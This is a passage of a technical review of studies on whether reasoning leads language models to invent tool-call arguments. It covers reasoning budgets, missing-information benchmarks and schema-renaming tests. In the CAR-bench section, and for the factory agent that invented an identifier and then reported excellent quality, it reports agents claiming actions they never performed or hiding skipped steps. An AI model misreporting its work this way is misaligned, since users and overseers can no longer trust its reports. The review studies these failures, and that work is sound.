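At 256 tokens, 52% of the calls counted have wrong arguments, but this doesn't establish that long reasoning makes arguments worse. The rate covers only 105 calls, against 192 at 32 tokens, and the 87 or more tasks that dropped out may have been the ones with easy arguments. All 55 calls with wrong arguments at 256 tokens could even have been on tasks where the model already had an argument wrong at 32. In that case, the longer budget would have made the choice of function worse, but not the arguments. Results for each task would settle this, but the published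 breakdown has only totals.

A follow-up experiment avoids the problem by having a program write the function name. After the model reasons, the program finds which listed name the model gives the highest probability and writes it into the call, and the model fills in only the arguments. For the 7B model, this procedure picked the right function on all 200 tasks at both 32 and 256 tokens, so the failure rates at the two lengths cover the same tasks. The call still failed on 36.5% of them at 32 tokens and 66.5% at 256. For the 1.5B model, the failures attributable to arguments rose from 36.0% to 42.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

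The 7B result is therefore the best evidence in the paper that longer reasoning harms arguments. However, inserting the function's name also lowers the score. With 32 tokens of reasoning, the 7B model scored 82.5% when it wrote the whole call and 63.5% when the program supplied the name. The failures also include malformed calls, which have little in common with ungrounded values such as "rossi_001". In two of the three examples that Qi prints, the model starts a new user's turn where the arguments should be.

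The same follow-up casts doubt on Qi's explanation that the collapse happens because long reasoning leads the model to the wrong function. After 256 tokens of free reasoning, the 1.5B model chose a wrong function from the list on 28% of tasks and an invented one on 18%. Yet when the program compared only the listed names after reasoning of the same length, the right one ranked first every time. The model may have finished with the user's request, gone on to another question, and written a call for that. This would explain why a request about the weather ended in a call to a nonexistent function named "photosynthesis.process". Qi doesn't test the idea, but if it is right, much of the collapse comes from models failing to stop reasoning, and developers of reasoning models train them to stop.

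Qi's remedy is a function-routing prompt, which makes the model write a function name and the key arguments, in about 30 tokens, before it writes the call. The prompt eliminated invented and wrong functions. With it, the 1.5B model scored 64.0% and the 7B model scored 83.0%, almost the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. Because the models always chose the right function, the remaining failures must be in the arguments or the format. Listing the arguments first did not make them more accurate. For the 1.5B model, the remaining failures made up 36% of tasks, compared with 32% for argument errors under free reasoning.

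None of these figures separates invented values from other wrong arguments. The tasks also give a model little reason to invent values, since each task has a reference answer that the model is supposed to work out from the request.

### Reasoning attached to individual arguments

*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the reasoning inside the call. It adds a "think" argument to every tool's schema, where the model explains what it is about to do. For complicated arguments, it also replaces the plain value with a short piece of reasoning followed by the value. The harness removes the reasoning before it runs the tool, so the tool receives an ordinary call.

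The model gives separate reasoning for each argument that scores above 0.6 on a formula. The score is based on how much the argument depends on other arguments, how complex its type is, and how strict its validation rules are. In a database query, for example, the model would justify its choice of table separately from its choice of filters.

In the Rossi's call, the model might write such a note just before the party size, saying that the user never gave a number. That would expose the gap, but too late for the model to abstain. A simple integer also might not score highly enough to get a note.

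Wei and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2024, on ToolBench, a collection of tasks built on more than 16,000 real web services. The pass rate, which is the share of tasks a model completes within ten tool calls, rose for every model. The average gains were small, ranging from 1.7 percentage points for GPT-4o (57.5% to 59.2%) to 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B (28.7% to 31.2%), but they were larger than the variation between the three runs of each test.

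The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the arguments on 1,000 cases per model. It rated the arguments written with reasoning better in 69.6% of comparisons and those written without it better in 18.2%, and called the rest ties. The arguments written without reasoning won mostly on simple functions with a single argument, where Wei and colleagues think reasoning added needless complexity. They also report that omissions fell by 38%, but don't give the counts.

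The judge's preference was nearly four to one, but completed tasks rose by only two points, so most of the improvements it found evidently made no difference to whether the task succeeded. The description of the comparison lists both sets of arguments and the function definitions as the judge's inputs, but not the user's request. The judge may have had the request too, since the criteria included relevance to the context. Without it, the judge could not have distinguished a grounded value from a plausible invention.

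Completeness was another criterion. The fall in omissions is an improvement if the model added values the user had supplied, but it makes calls worse if the model added values the user never gave. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the added values had support in the request.

Wei and colleagues refined the descriptions of the "think" arguments over five rounds using feedback from validation tasks, but they mention no similar tuning for the ordinary calls. Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions rather than reasoning.

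### Length, placement and stopping

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. A little reasoning helped in Qi's tests, and harm appeared in either study only when Qi made small models write at length. Wei and colleagues ran both versions of their test in ReAct, a common scheme in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, so their result is about adding reasoning next to the arguments in models that were already reasoning. They don't report how long the added notes were, so the lengths can't be compared with Qi's budgets.

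Placement may matter because a model has less chance to get a value wrong when it writes the value right after justifying it. In Qi's test, the model instead reasoned about the whole request in a single block before writing any arguments. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing an agent's scratchpad lowered its success on visual puzzles from 57.50% to 51.75%. That experiment also could not separate placement from length, because the drop could have come from losing either the extra tokens or the separate place to write them. A cleaner test for tool calls would give one model the same number of reasoning tokens either in a block before the call or divided among the arguments.

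The point at which reasoning becomes too long varies between experiments. In tests without tools, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that longer reasoning began to do harm on average at about 7,000 tokens, more than a hundred times the budget at which Qi's models began to decline. Cutting reasoning short explains only some of these losses, since *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) still found answers lost at larger budgets after excluding truncated runs.

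Neither Qi nor Wei and colleagues deliberately withheld a value that the call needed, so their results show how reasoning affects a model's handling of information it has. Reasoning could have a different effect when information is missing. *HalluWorld* (2026), another test without tools, hints at such a difference. Thinking mode reduced two Claude models' errors about what the context stated but increased their errors about what would follow from it.

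### Effort settings in current models

Vendors now offer the reasoning budget as an effort setting, often from "low" to "extra high". Most published tests of this setting report only whether the task succeeded. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a result on arguments. It tests nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking mode on and off. Its 200 tasks combine tool use with explicit rules, such as a limit on the number of calls. The strictest score counts only tasks that the model solves without breaking a rule at any point.

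Thinking raised that score for seven of the nine models. Seed-2.0-Pro gained the most, rising from 10.00% to 14.83%. The score fell for Kimi K2.5, from 10.67% to 7.67%, and for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.50% to 14.83%. The drop for Opus is within the variation between runs.

Ye and colleagues attribute both drops to overthinking. With thinking on, the two models sometimes rewrote argument values that the prompt had specified, then changed correct arguments while trying to fix the resulting errors. This happened less often with thinking off. Here, more reasoning did produce wrong arguments in capable models, but the models were replacing a value they had been given, as if the user had asked for 19:30 and the model had entered 19:00, rather than making up a missing one. Ye and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and the part of their explanation about failed corrections fits the results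 poorly. Failed corrections can't lower a score that already excludes any task with a violation, and Opus corrected a larger share of its violations with thinking on.

*CCTU* does not give a comparable breakdown of invented tools by mode. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares two variants of a model that operates a computer and reports 97 invented tool names from the ordinary variant and none from the thinking variant. All 97 occurred in two of 309 tasks, which suggests that the model got stuck repeating an error. The variants are also separate models, so the difference may come from their training.

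Changing an agent's effort setting affects more than how long it thinks before each call. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the setting for eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. On software repairs that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls as effort increased. The model also looked up the existing fix in the project's history more often, on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high.

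Longer runs give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each model call leads to one tool call, and 1% of tool calls contain an invented argument at every effort level. A run of 14.7 calls then has about a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 28.4 calls about 25%. A developer who counts failed runs would conclude that more thinking causes more invention, although the rate per call is the same. Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily shorten runs. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning.

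Models can also fail tasks at higher effort that they solved at lower effort. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight terminal tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. But most such counts rest on one run per setting, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, reversals were about as common as expected by chance. They did not classify the tool-call arguments in any of these runs.

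More thinking did not significantly help GPT-5.4 mini notice when it shouldn't act. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so on 61.5% of tasks at low effort and 65.8% at extra high, which is not a significant difference. The same model scored 60.5% at extra high effort in the main experiment, so two runs at one setting differed by more than the lowest and highest settings did.

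The wording of the prompt mattered far more. When Gloaguen and colleagues told the model to reproduce the bug first and to abstain if there was nothing to fix, it left the code alone on 88.5% of tasks. When they told it only to reproduce the bug first, the figure was 47.5%. But the prompt that mentioned abstaining also made the model leave the code alone more often when the existing fix was incomplete and the bug was still there. The experiment concerns needless edits, but a similar choice between acting and holding back arises when a booking request lacks a party size.

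## Benchmarks in which the user leaves information out

The most direct way to test whether a model invents arguments is to remove a required detail from the user's request. For example, a researcher can remove "for six" from "Book a table for six at Rossi's on Friday at 19:30" and record how the model handles the `party_size` argument. The model can ask the user, look the value up with another tool, decline, or make up a number.

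The right response depends on what information is missing. For example, a model booking a restaurant should ask the user for the party size but look up the restaurant's identifier. Benchmarks differ in which of these responses they allow and which failures they count, so a low score isn't always evidence that the model invented an argument.

An invented identifier can do as much damage as a wrong party size if the tool doesn't reject it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, that analysed data from a simulated factory. When asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent made up an identifier for it. The query matched no records, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent, although it had the highest defect rate on the line that week. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls whose arguments accepted any text,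 the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

This behaviour isn't limited to one model. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), earlier tests on the NoisyToolBench benchmark showed that models tend to make up plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking the user for them. To learn whether reasoning changes this, researchers have to run the same model with reasoning on and off.

### Nine models with reasoning on and off

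In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) ran the cleanest comparison of this kind. They gave nine open models biomedical tools for jobs such as analysing scans and searching clinical trials. In 174 of the requests, a value the tool required was missing. Each model answered each request once with reasoning on and once with it off. A program counted the missing value as invented if the model filled it in with something that had no source in the request or the tool's schema.

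The table below shows how often that happened. It also shows how often each model chose the right tool on 1,645 complete requests, because a model can avoid inventing values by making fewer calls.

| Model | Invented the missing value, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Right tool on complete requests, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.9% | 0% | 81.8% | 72.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 19.5% | 0% | 90.3% | 60.5% |
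| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.7% | 16.1% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 56.9% | 9.2% | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.6% | 17.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1% | 31.0% | 96.2% | 92.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 10.9% (lowest setting) | 19.0% | 96.2% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48.9% | 10.9% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 52.3% | 9.2% | 94.0% | 95.3% |

Eight of the nine models invented the missing value less often with reasoning on. Their combined rate fell from 41% of requests without reasoning to 12% with it. These eight models also became less likely to fill the gap with a value the user had given for something else. An example would be booking a table for 19 people because the user asked for 19:30.

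With reasoning on, the smallest Gemma and Nemotron models never invented a missing value, but they also failed to make a call on 24% and 36.5%, respectively, of the requests that included all the necessary information. Much of their apparent caution may be a general failure to call tools.

That explanation doesn't work for Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 4 26B-A4B or the larger Nemotron. With reasoning on, all three chose the right tool slightly more often when the request was complete, and made up values far less often when it was incomplete. Their combined invention rate fell from 55% to 11%. These three pairs are the strongest evidence in these benchmarks that reasoning reduces ungrounded values.

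Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, showed the opposite pattern. Its reasoning cannot be turned off, so Tzanis and Klontzas compared its lowest reasoning level, at which it wrote an average of 340 tokens per request, with the higher level, at which it wrote 733. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a difference in results this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, which is weak evidence when the table contains nine comparisons.

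Tzanis and Klontzas developed a rival method, in which a model picks each argument from a list of options instead of writing it, and one of their scores strongly favours that method. They report that the language models handled at most 5.7% of the incomplete requests correctly, while their own agents handled 86% to 94%. To count as correct, a language model had to call the right tool and leave out the required argument. It failed if it asked the user for the missing value without making a call, even though a good assistant would do this. The counts of invented arguments don't depend on this rule.

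Reasoning less consistently reduces the invention of values that were not required. By the researchers' lower estimates, between 5.5% and 19.7% of all calls, including those for complete requests, contained at least one invented value. Most of these values were settings the user had never mentioned, such as file paths or a statistical model's training options. With reasoning on, four models clearly invented such values in a smaller share of calls, and Muse Glimmer did so in a larger share. For the other four models, the estimates with reasoning on and off overlap.

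A model that goes through the arguments before writing the call may notice that a required value is missing, but optional settings don't prompt the same check. Some of the settings may also have been sensible choices, since the program checked only whether each value had a source, not whether it suited the task.

Reasoning also reduced invented argument names in the three models that produced any. The smaller Gemma used them in 3.6% of its calls without reasoning and 1.8% with it. None of the nine models called a tool that didn't exist.

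### Ambiguous requests in a car

The single-reply test above could not examine how a model with tools decides whether to ask the user or find the answer itself. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates an in-car assistant that has 58 tools and 19 rules to follow, with a second language model playing the driver. It includes 100 ordinary tasks, 50 ambiguous ones, and 90 in which something the assistant needs is missing.

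In one ambiguous task, the driver wants to change the destination to Paris but doesn't choose among the available routes. The navigation tool requires a route identifier. If the car's stored preferences show that the driver always wants the fastest route, the assistant should look that up. Otherwise, it should ask. An assistant that does neither can still pass a real identifier that an earlier tool returned. A check for made-up strings wouldn't detect that the assistant had no basis for choosing that route over the others.

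In the other 90 tasks, Kirmayr and colleagues removed a tool, one of a tool's arguments, or part of a tool's result. The assistant passes if it admits that it can't do what the driver asked and makes no tool or rule errors. They call these "Hallucination tasks", but the assistant can fail without inventing an argument, for example by claiming to have done something it never attempted.

The table shows success on a single attempt and, in brackets, the share of tasks a model solved in all three attempts.

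| Model | Thinking | Something missing | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 59% (48%) | 58% (46%) |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 74% (57%) | 56% (42%) |
| GPT-5 | on | 74% (60%) | 46% (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 60% (46%) | 42% (32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 56% (41%) | 38% (22%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 37% (32%) | 28% (22%) |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 39% (31%) | 34% (22%) |

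No model reliably handled even half of the ambiguous requests. The thinking models generally did better than the others, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash appears both with and without thinking. Thinking raised its single-attempt success by 19 percentage points when something was missing and by 10 when the request was ambiguous.

On ambiguous requests, however, thinking didn't make Gemini more consistent. With or without thinking, it solved 11 of the 50 tasks in all three attempts. It solved 26 at least once with thinking, compared with 17 without. Thinking sometimes led it to the missing information, but not consistently enough for a driver to rely on it.

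Kirmayr and colleagues classified about 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks as premature actions. This category includes cases where GPT-5 acted on its best guess and cases where it asked the driver a question that the car's own data could have answered, so the figure is not a rate of invented arguments. In a check of five GPT-5 attempts at each task, errors by the simulated driver were the only reason GPT-5 did not succeed on all five attempts for 4 of the 50 ambiguous tasks.

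When something was missing, GPT-4.1 claimed to have completed actions it could not have performed in about 40% of the failures the researchers examined. GPT-5 did this less, but in about 70% of its failures it concealed that it had skipped a secondary step, such as a required weather check. Users would have trouble detecting either fault, and neither shows up as a wrong argument in a tool call.

BFCL and ToolSandbox (an earlier test with a simulated user) also withhold tools, but Kirmayr and colleagues note that they don't remove individual arguments from a tool or parts of its result. BFCL does include conversations in which the user leaves out a value, as Alkhouli and colleagues point out, but its single score doesn't separate invented values from other errors.

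### Values used before the model has them

Sometimes the model has no one to ask and must get a missing value from another tool. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, which generates such tasks. It creates functions with meaningless names, such as "func_yep", and gives each variable a random three-digit value. The model has to work out which functions to call, and in what order, to find the value of a target variable. If the model passes a wrong number, the function returns another wrong number instead of an error.

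GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks that needed five functions, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. With 20 functions, the figures fell to 15.0% and 0.2%. Maekawa and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently outperform general-purpose ones, but the reasoning model Qwen3 solved 11.0% of the five-function tasks, slightly less than GPT-4.1.

The most common error in every model was using a variable before obtaining its value, which made up 79.6% of GPT-5's errors and 73.2% of GPT-4.1's. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show which model makes this error more often. The error totals, 6,054 for GPT-5 and 3,597 for GPT-4.1, don't show this either, because GPT-5 made many more calls.

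Maekawa and colleagues don't report the share of calls that used a value the model didn't have, but their success rates and average call counts imply it. The share was about 26% for both GPT-5, which made roughly 18,500 calls, and GPT-4.1, which made about 10,100. It was about 45% for GPT-5-mini and 39% for GPT-4.1-mini. The reasoning models did no better by this measure, even though GPT-5 completed far more tasks.

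That comparison is still rough because the models weren't making calls at the same points in the tasks. GPT-4.1 stopped after an average of 12 calls on the 20-function tasks it failed, while GPT-5 continued for nearly 24 and so spent more time on the difficult later steps. The models also didn't make up all of these values from nothing. In one failed run, GPT-5 called the final function with numbers it had obtained from irrelevant functions.

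Many of the failures seem to happen because the model loses track of what it knows. When the functions also returned a list of all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, although the list contained no new information. Reasoning also helps, either with keeping track of these values or with planning the calls. When Maekawa and colleagues cut GPT-5's reasoning budget from medium to minimal on five-function tasks, it solved fewer than 20% in every setting that included irrelevant functions. They didn't report the types of error at the minimal budget, so this result doesn't show whether the model invented more values.

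### Noticing a gap and doing something about it

A model may recognise that a request is incomplete and make the call anyway. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, measured recognition separately. Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 1,749 requests and 906 working tools. In 599 requests, they removed information that a tool needed, then asked each model whether the request contained enough information to complete the task.

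Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the missing information 42% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Among Meta's Llama models, the detection rate rose from 2% with 8 billion weights to 19% with 70 billion, then fell to 11% with 405 billion. None of these is a reasoning model, so the results apply only if "stronger" means larger or more capable.

Whether a model reports missing information is also a poor predictor of how it acts. When Treviño and colleagues added a tool for asking a person, GPT-4o used it on 58% of the incomplete requests, although it reported missing information in only 21% of them. Its success rate rose from 36% to 61%. A low reporting rate in this test therefore doesn't show that a model would invent a value if it had an easy way to ask.

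Success rates have the opposite problem, because they count lucky guesses as successes. GPT-4o completed a third of the incomplete requests after reporting that nothing was missing. In one example, a user asks how "the stock" is doing without naming a company, and a model that assumes the user means the S&P 500 index gets credit for a correct answer. GPT-4o's success rate was five points higher than Claude's, although Claude detected more than twice as many gaps.

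More recent models still tend to act before asking for clarification. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into the instructions for tasks that at least two of three models had solved. Its "parameter" faults include vague values and distracting details as well as missing values, so the results don't isolate the effect of missing information. These faults cut the success of seven models, including GPT-5.2, by an average of 50% on operating system and database tasks and 20% on web service tasks.

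Bao and colleagues also recorded whether agents used a high-risk tool before asking for clarification. On the operating-system and database tasks, agents did so about 70% of the time when the request had a parameter fault. Letting agents ask questions raised success on those tasks by 11.5 to 22.6 percentage points for six of the seven models. The gain for GPT-5.2 is hard to interpret because its score without questions is 46.33% in one table and 21.95% in another.

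With web services, agents did worse when they could ask questions. Some began to produce malformed calls once they could switch between asking questions and calling tools. Others mistook an ordinary technical error for missing information and gave up. An agent should ask when a detail such as the party size is missing, but it also has to recognise when it already has the information it needs.

### When a sound inference counts as invention

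CONFETTI, the benchmark that counts an inferred airport code as hallucinated, does not directly test what models do when the user leaves information out. Alkhouli and colleagues scored arguments only at points where the human annotator had made a call. The annotator had judged that the conversation contained enough information to proceed, so asking the user was never the reference answer. The score therefore measures how models fill in arguments when a call is appropriate, and gives little evidence of whether they would stop when it isn't.

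To see how much CONFETTI's rule can penalise good inference, suppose a set of requests has 100 places for an argument. The user states 80 of the values, a careful reader could infer another 15, and nobody could know the last 5. Three models fill them in as follows:

| Model | What it fills in | Valid if the value must be stated | Valid if sound inference is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | the 80 stated values | 80 of 80, or 100% | 100% |
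| Infers well | the 80 stated and 15 inferred values | 80 of 95, or 84% | 100% |
| Also guesses | all 100 | 80 of 100, or 80% | 95% |

Under the strict rule, 16% of the arguments from the model that infers well count as hallucinated, although it made nothing up. It scores only four points above the model that guesses, and the model that can't work out an airport code ranks highest.

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses a more sensible rule. It fails any call with an invented value but allows default settings and obvious inferences, such as a limit of 5 when the user asks for the "top 5". The judge has to decide which inferences are obvious, so results depend more on the judge's opinion than they do under CONFETTI's rule.

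The model ranking below uses CONFETTI's published figures for the percentage of argument values that the judge accepted in calls to the right tool.

| Model | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% |
| Nova Pro | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.1% |
| Command R+ | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.2% |
| Nova Micro | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% |
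| Mistral Large | 51.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% |

Within each vendor's range, the larger or newer model does better, even under a scoring rule that penalises inference. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 32 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet. The more capable models apparently kept closer to what the user said. But all these models date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so the ranking can't show the effect of such reasoning.

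### What a ranking of models can show

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in more than reasoning, so a gap between them in CAR-bench or FuncBenchGen doesn't show what reasoning contributed. The table below starts with the comparisons that change only the amount of reasoning.

| Models compared | What changes | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models (Tzanis and Klontzas) | reasoning on or off | inventing a missing required value | less often with reasoning, in all eight |
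| Muse Glimmer 30B (Tzanis and Klontzas) | more or less reasoning | inventing a missing required value | more often with more reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kirmayr and colleagues) | thinking on or off | success when a tool, argument or result is missing | better with thinking |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kirmayr and colleagues) | thinking on or off | solving an ambiguous task three times out of three | no difference |
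| GPT-5 (Maekawa and colleagues) | medium or minimal budget | completing a chain of calls | better with the medium budget |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 (Maekawa and colleagues) | different models | using a value not yet obtained, per call | about the same |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini (Maekawa and colleagues) | different models | using a value not yet obtained, per call | more often in the reasoning model |
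| Llama 405B and 70B (Treviño and colleagues) | mainly size | noticing missing information | worse in the larger model |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Sonnet (Alkhouli and colleagues) | model generation | keeping to values stated in the conversation | better in the newer model |

A model can also have a low error count because it makes few calls. In FuncBenchGen, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 errors, while every other model made thousands. It solved fewer than a third of the five-function tasks, and on the tasks it failed, it usually gave up after about one call. The error count alone would make it look like the most careful model in the test.

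The scores in *DRIFT-BENCH* have the same weakness. An agent that never uses a high-risk tool gets a full safety score, whether it chose not to use one or failed before reaching that step. The benchmark measures robustness as the percentage of its original success rate that a model loses, which favors models that started with a low rate. On web-service tasks with parameter faults, GPT-OSS-120B lost under 3% of its success rate, falling from 41.9% to 40.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 24% but still completed 64.1% of the tasks.

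Testing the same model on complete requests, as Tzanis and Klontzas did, exposes this kind of false caution. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Models that offer a reasoning mode have presumably all had this training, and turning the mode off doesn't undo it. Qwen3.5-4B made up the missing value on more than half of the requests when it couldn't reason first. Reasoning training may have caused some of that guessing, but only testing a version of the model from before the training could show whether it did.

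## Tests that rename tools and arguments

A model can also get an argument wrong when the request contains everything it needs. Suppose a restaurant's booking system calls the number of guests `covers` instead of `party_size`, and the schema explains what `covers` means. When a user asks for a table for six, a model that follows the schema writes `covers=6`, but one that falls back on the name it has seen in many other booking tools writes `party_size=6`, which has the right value but an invented argument name.

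Renaming tests measure how often a model calls tools from habit instead of following the schema it is given. Researchers change the tool's name, description or argument names but keep the task solvable. A model that follows the schema should do about as well as before, so a drop in performance suggests that the model being tested relies on habit.

### Six versions of the same tool

Qi and colleagues wrote six configurations for each of about 1,000 requests. The table shows how the flight tool changes across the configurations for one request, in which a user wants to fly to Paris with a group of five. It also shows the error rates of Llama-3.1-8B over all the requests. The wrong-tool rates for the two configurations with renamed arguments are calculated from the published overall rates.

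| Configuration | Tool name | Passenger argument | Wrong tool | Argument errors among right-tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | book_flight | passenger_count | 22.8% | 12.4% |
| Tool renamed | trip_reservation | passenger_count | 50.4% | 14.1% |
| Description rewritten | book_flight | passenger_count | 31.6% | 13.8% |
| Arguments renamed | book_flight | pax_count | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| All three changed | air_route_reserve | pax_count | 46.6% | 24.3% |
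| Similar tools added | book_flight | passenger_count | 38.0% | 15.7% |

Renaming the tool more than doubled the rate of wrong tool choices but barely affected the arguments. Renaming the arguments increased argument errors but barely affected tool choice. Qwen-3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

Qi and colleagues also applied five published methods for reducing tool hallucination, all tuned on the standard configuration. Three train the model and two adjust its internal activations. On average, the methods lowered the error rate on that configuration by 7.5 percentage points but added a total of 13 points across the other five, an effect Qi and colleagues call "hallucination escape". The effect consists almost entirely of errors in tool choice, since no method changed the rate of argument errors by more than 1.5 points in any configuration.

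### Measuring a habit by hiding the schema

To find out what a model expects, Qi and colleagues gave it a request and the name of a tool but hid the schema. They sampled ten calls and checked how consistently the model used the same argument names. If $P_i$ is the set of names in call $i$ and $P_{\text{mode}}$ is the most common set, the strength of the habit is their average overlap:

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{|P_i \cap P_{\text{mode}}|}{|P_i \cup P_{\text{mode}}|}$$

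Suppose seven of ten calls to `book_table` use restaurant, date, time and party_size, while the other three use venue, date, time and guests. The two sets share two of six distinct names, so each of the three calls has an overlap of one third with the more common set. The habit strength is (7 + 3 × ⅓) / 10, or 0.8. A model that always chose the same names would score 1.

Across six models and 300 requests, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. Qi and colleagues then showed each model two versions of the schema, one that matched its habit and one with different argument names or types. They divided the requests into fifths by habit strength.

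When the schema matched Llama-3.1-8B's habit, the model invented an argument name in 3% to 4% of calls to the right tool, whether the habit was weak or strong. When the schema conflicted with the habit, the rate rose with the habit's strength, from 8.4% in the weakest fifth to 35.0% in the strongest.

### Larger models have stronger habits but make fewer errors

Two pairs of models in the study come from the same family and differ mainly in size, so comparing the models in each pair tests "stronger" in the sense of more capable. The error rates below are for the 20% of requests where each model's habit was strongest.

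| Model | Average habit strength | Invented names, schema matches | Invented names, schema conflicts | Wrong values, schema matches | Wrong values, schema conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.63 | 3.5% | 35.0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama 70B | 0.68 | 2.2% | 25.3% | 2.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 3.0% | 32.2% | 3.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.71 | 1.5% | 22.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |

The larger model in each pair has a stronger tendency to use the usual names, yet it made about 30% fewer errors of both kinds when the schema conflicted with that tendency. More capable models are apparently also better at overriding it. A conflict still multiplied the rate of invented names by 11 or more in both larger models, and by 10 in Llama 8B.

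Each fifth in the table has only about 60 requests, so the gap between 35.0% and 25.3% is about six calls and could easily be chance. The two models may also have had their strongest habits on different requests. Averaging all five fifths gives a more reliable comparison, in which invented names fell from 21.8% to 15.1% in the Llama pair and from 19.5% to 13.2% in the Qwen pair. If the larger model were no better, gaps this large would each arise less than 5% of the time, assuming the two sets of calls are independent.

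Wrong values also became less common on ordinary benchmarks, which use standard names and have far more requests. Averaged over four of these benchmarks, they fell from 7.3% to 5.8% in the Llama pair and from 6.2% to 4.7% in the Qwen pair.

Values depend less on habit than names do. The correlation between habit strength and errors under conflict was 0.50 to 0.64 for invented names and 0.30 to 0.38 for wrong values. The gap is partly because the habit score covers only the names a model prefers, not the values it would put under them.

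A model's habits can still affect how it formats values. *Hammer* (2024), which proposes a training method for tool calls, gives the example of a "timeout" argument that is usually a whole number of seconds. If a new tool expects text such as "10s", a model may still write 10. That argument is incorrect, but it isn't ungrounded if the user asked for ten seconds.

Renaming tests can show only a limited amount about invention because every request in the study has a valid solution, so a model has no missing value to make up. Filling in a party size of 2 by default may well be a habit too, but these experiments didn't measure such habits.

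### Why size doesn't answer the question about reasoning

Qi and colleagues compared models by size, which doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason. When they timed their models, the average output was about 45 tokens, little more than the call itself, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of written reasoning either. Two pairs of open models are also too few to establish a general rule about size.

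Size also looks less helpful in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests 21 models under disturbances that developers have met in real systems. Some of the largest losses came from combining misleading descriptions with an abbreviated name for the right tool. Disturbances of this sort to names and descriptions lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 40.9 percentage points at 8 billion weights, 46.4 at 14 billion and 36.6 at 32 billion. In the LoopTool family, the larger model lost more accuracy.

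The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. Zhou and colleagues compare how much accuracy each model loses, rather than how many errors it makes. By that measure, the Llama models in the renaming study also differ little. Renaming the tool raised wrong choices by 27.6 points in the 8B model and 24.4 in the 70B model, although the 70B model made fewer errors both before and after. Zhou and colleagues' disturbances also mainly affect which tool a model picks, so they don't test the finding about argument names.

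Recent models seem to handle renamed tools much better. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Their average success rate fell only from 97.9% to 93.0% when tools were renamed, sometimes to names resembling internal codes. The tasks were different and easier, so better models don't explain all of the smaller drop. The benchmark also did not rename arguments. Still, the result is a reason not to apply error rates of 25% or 35% from small open models to current commercial ones.

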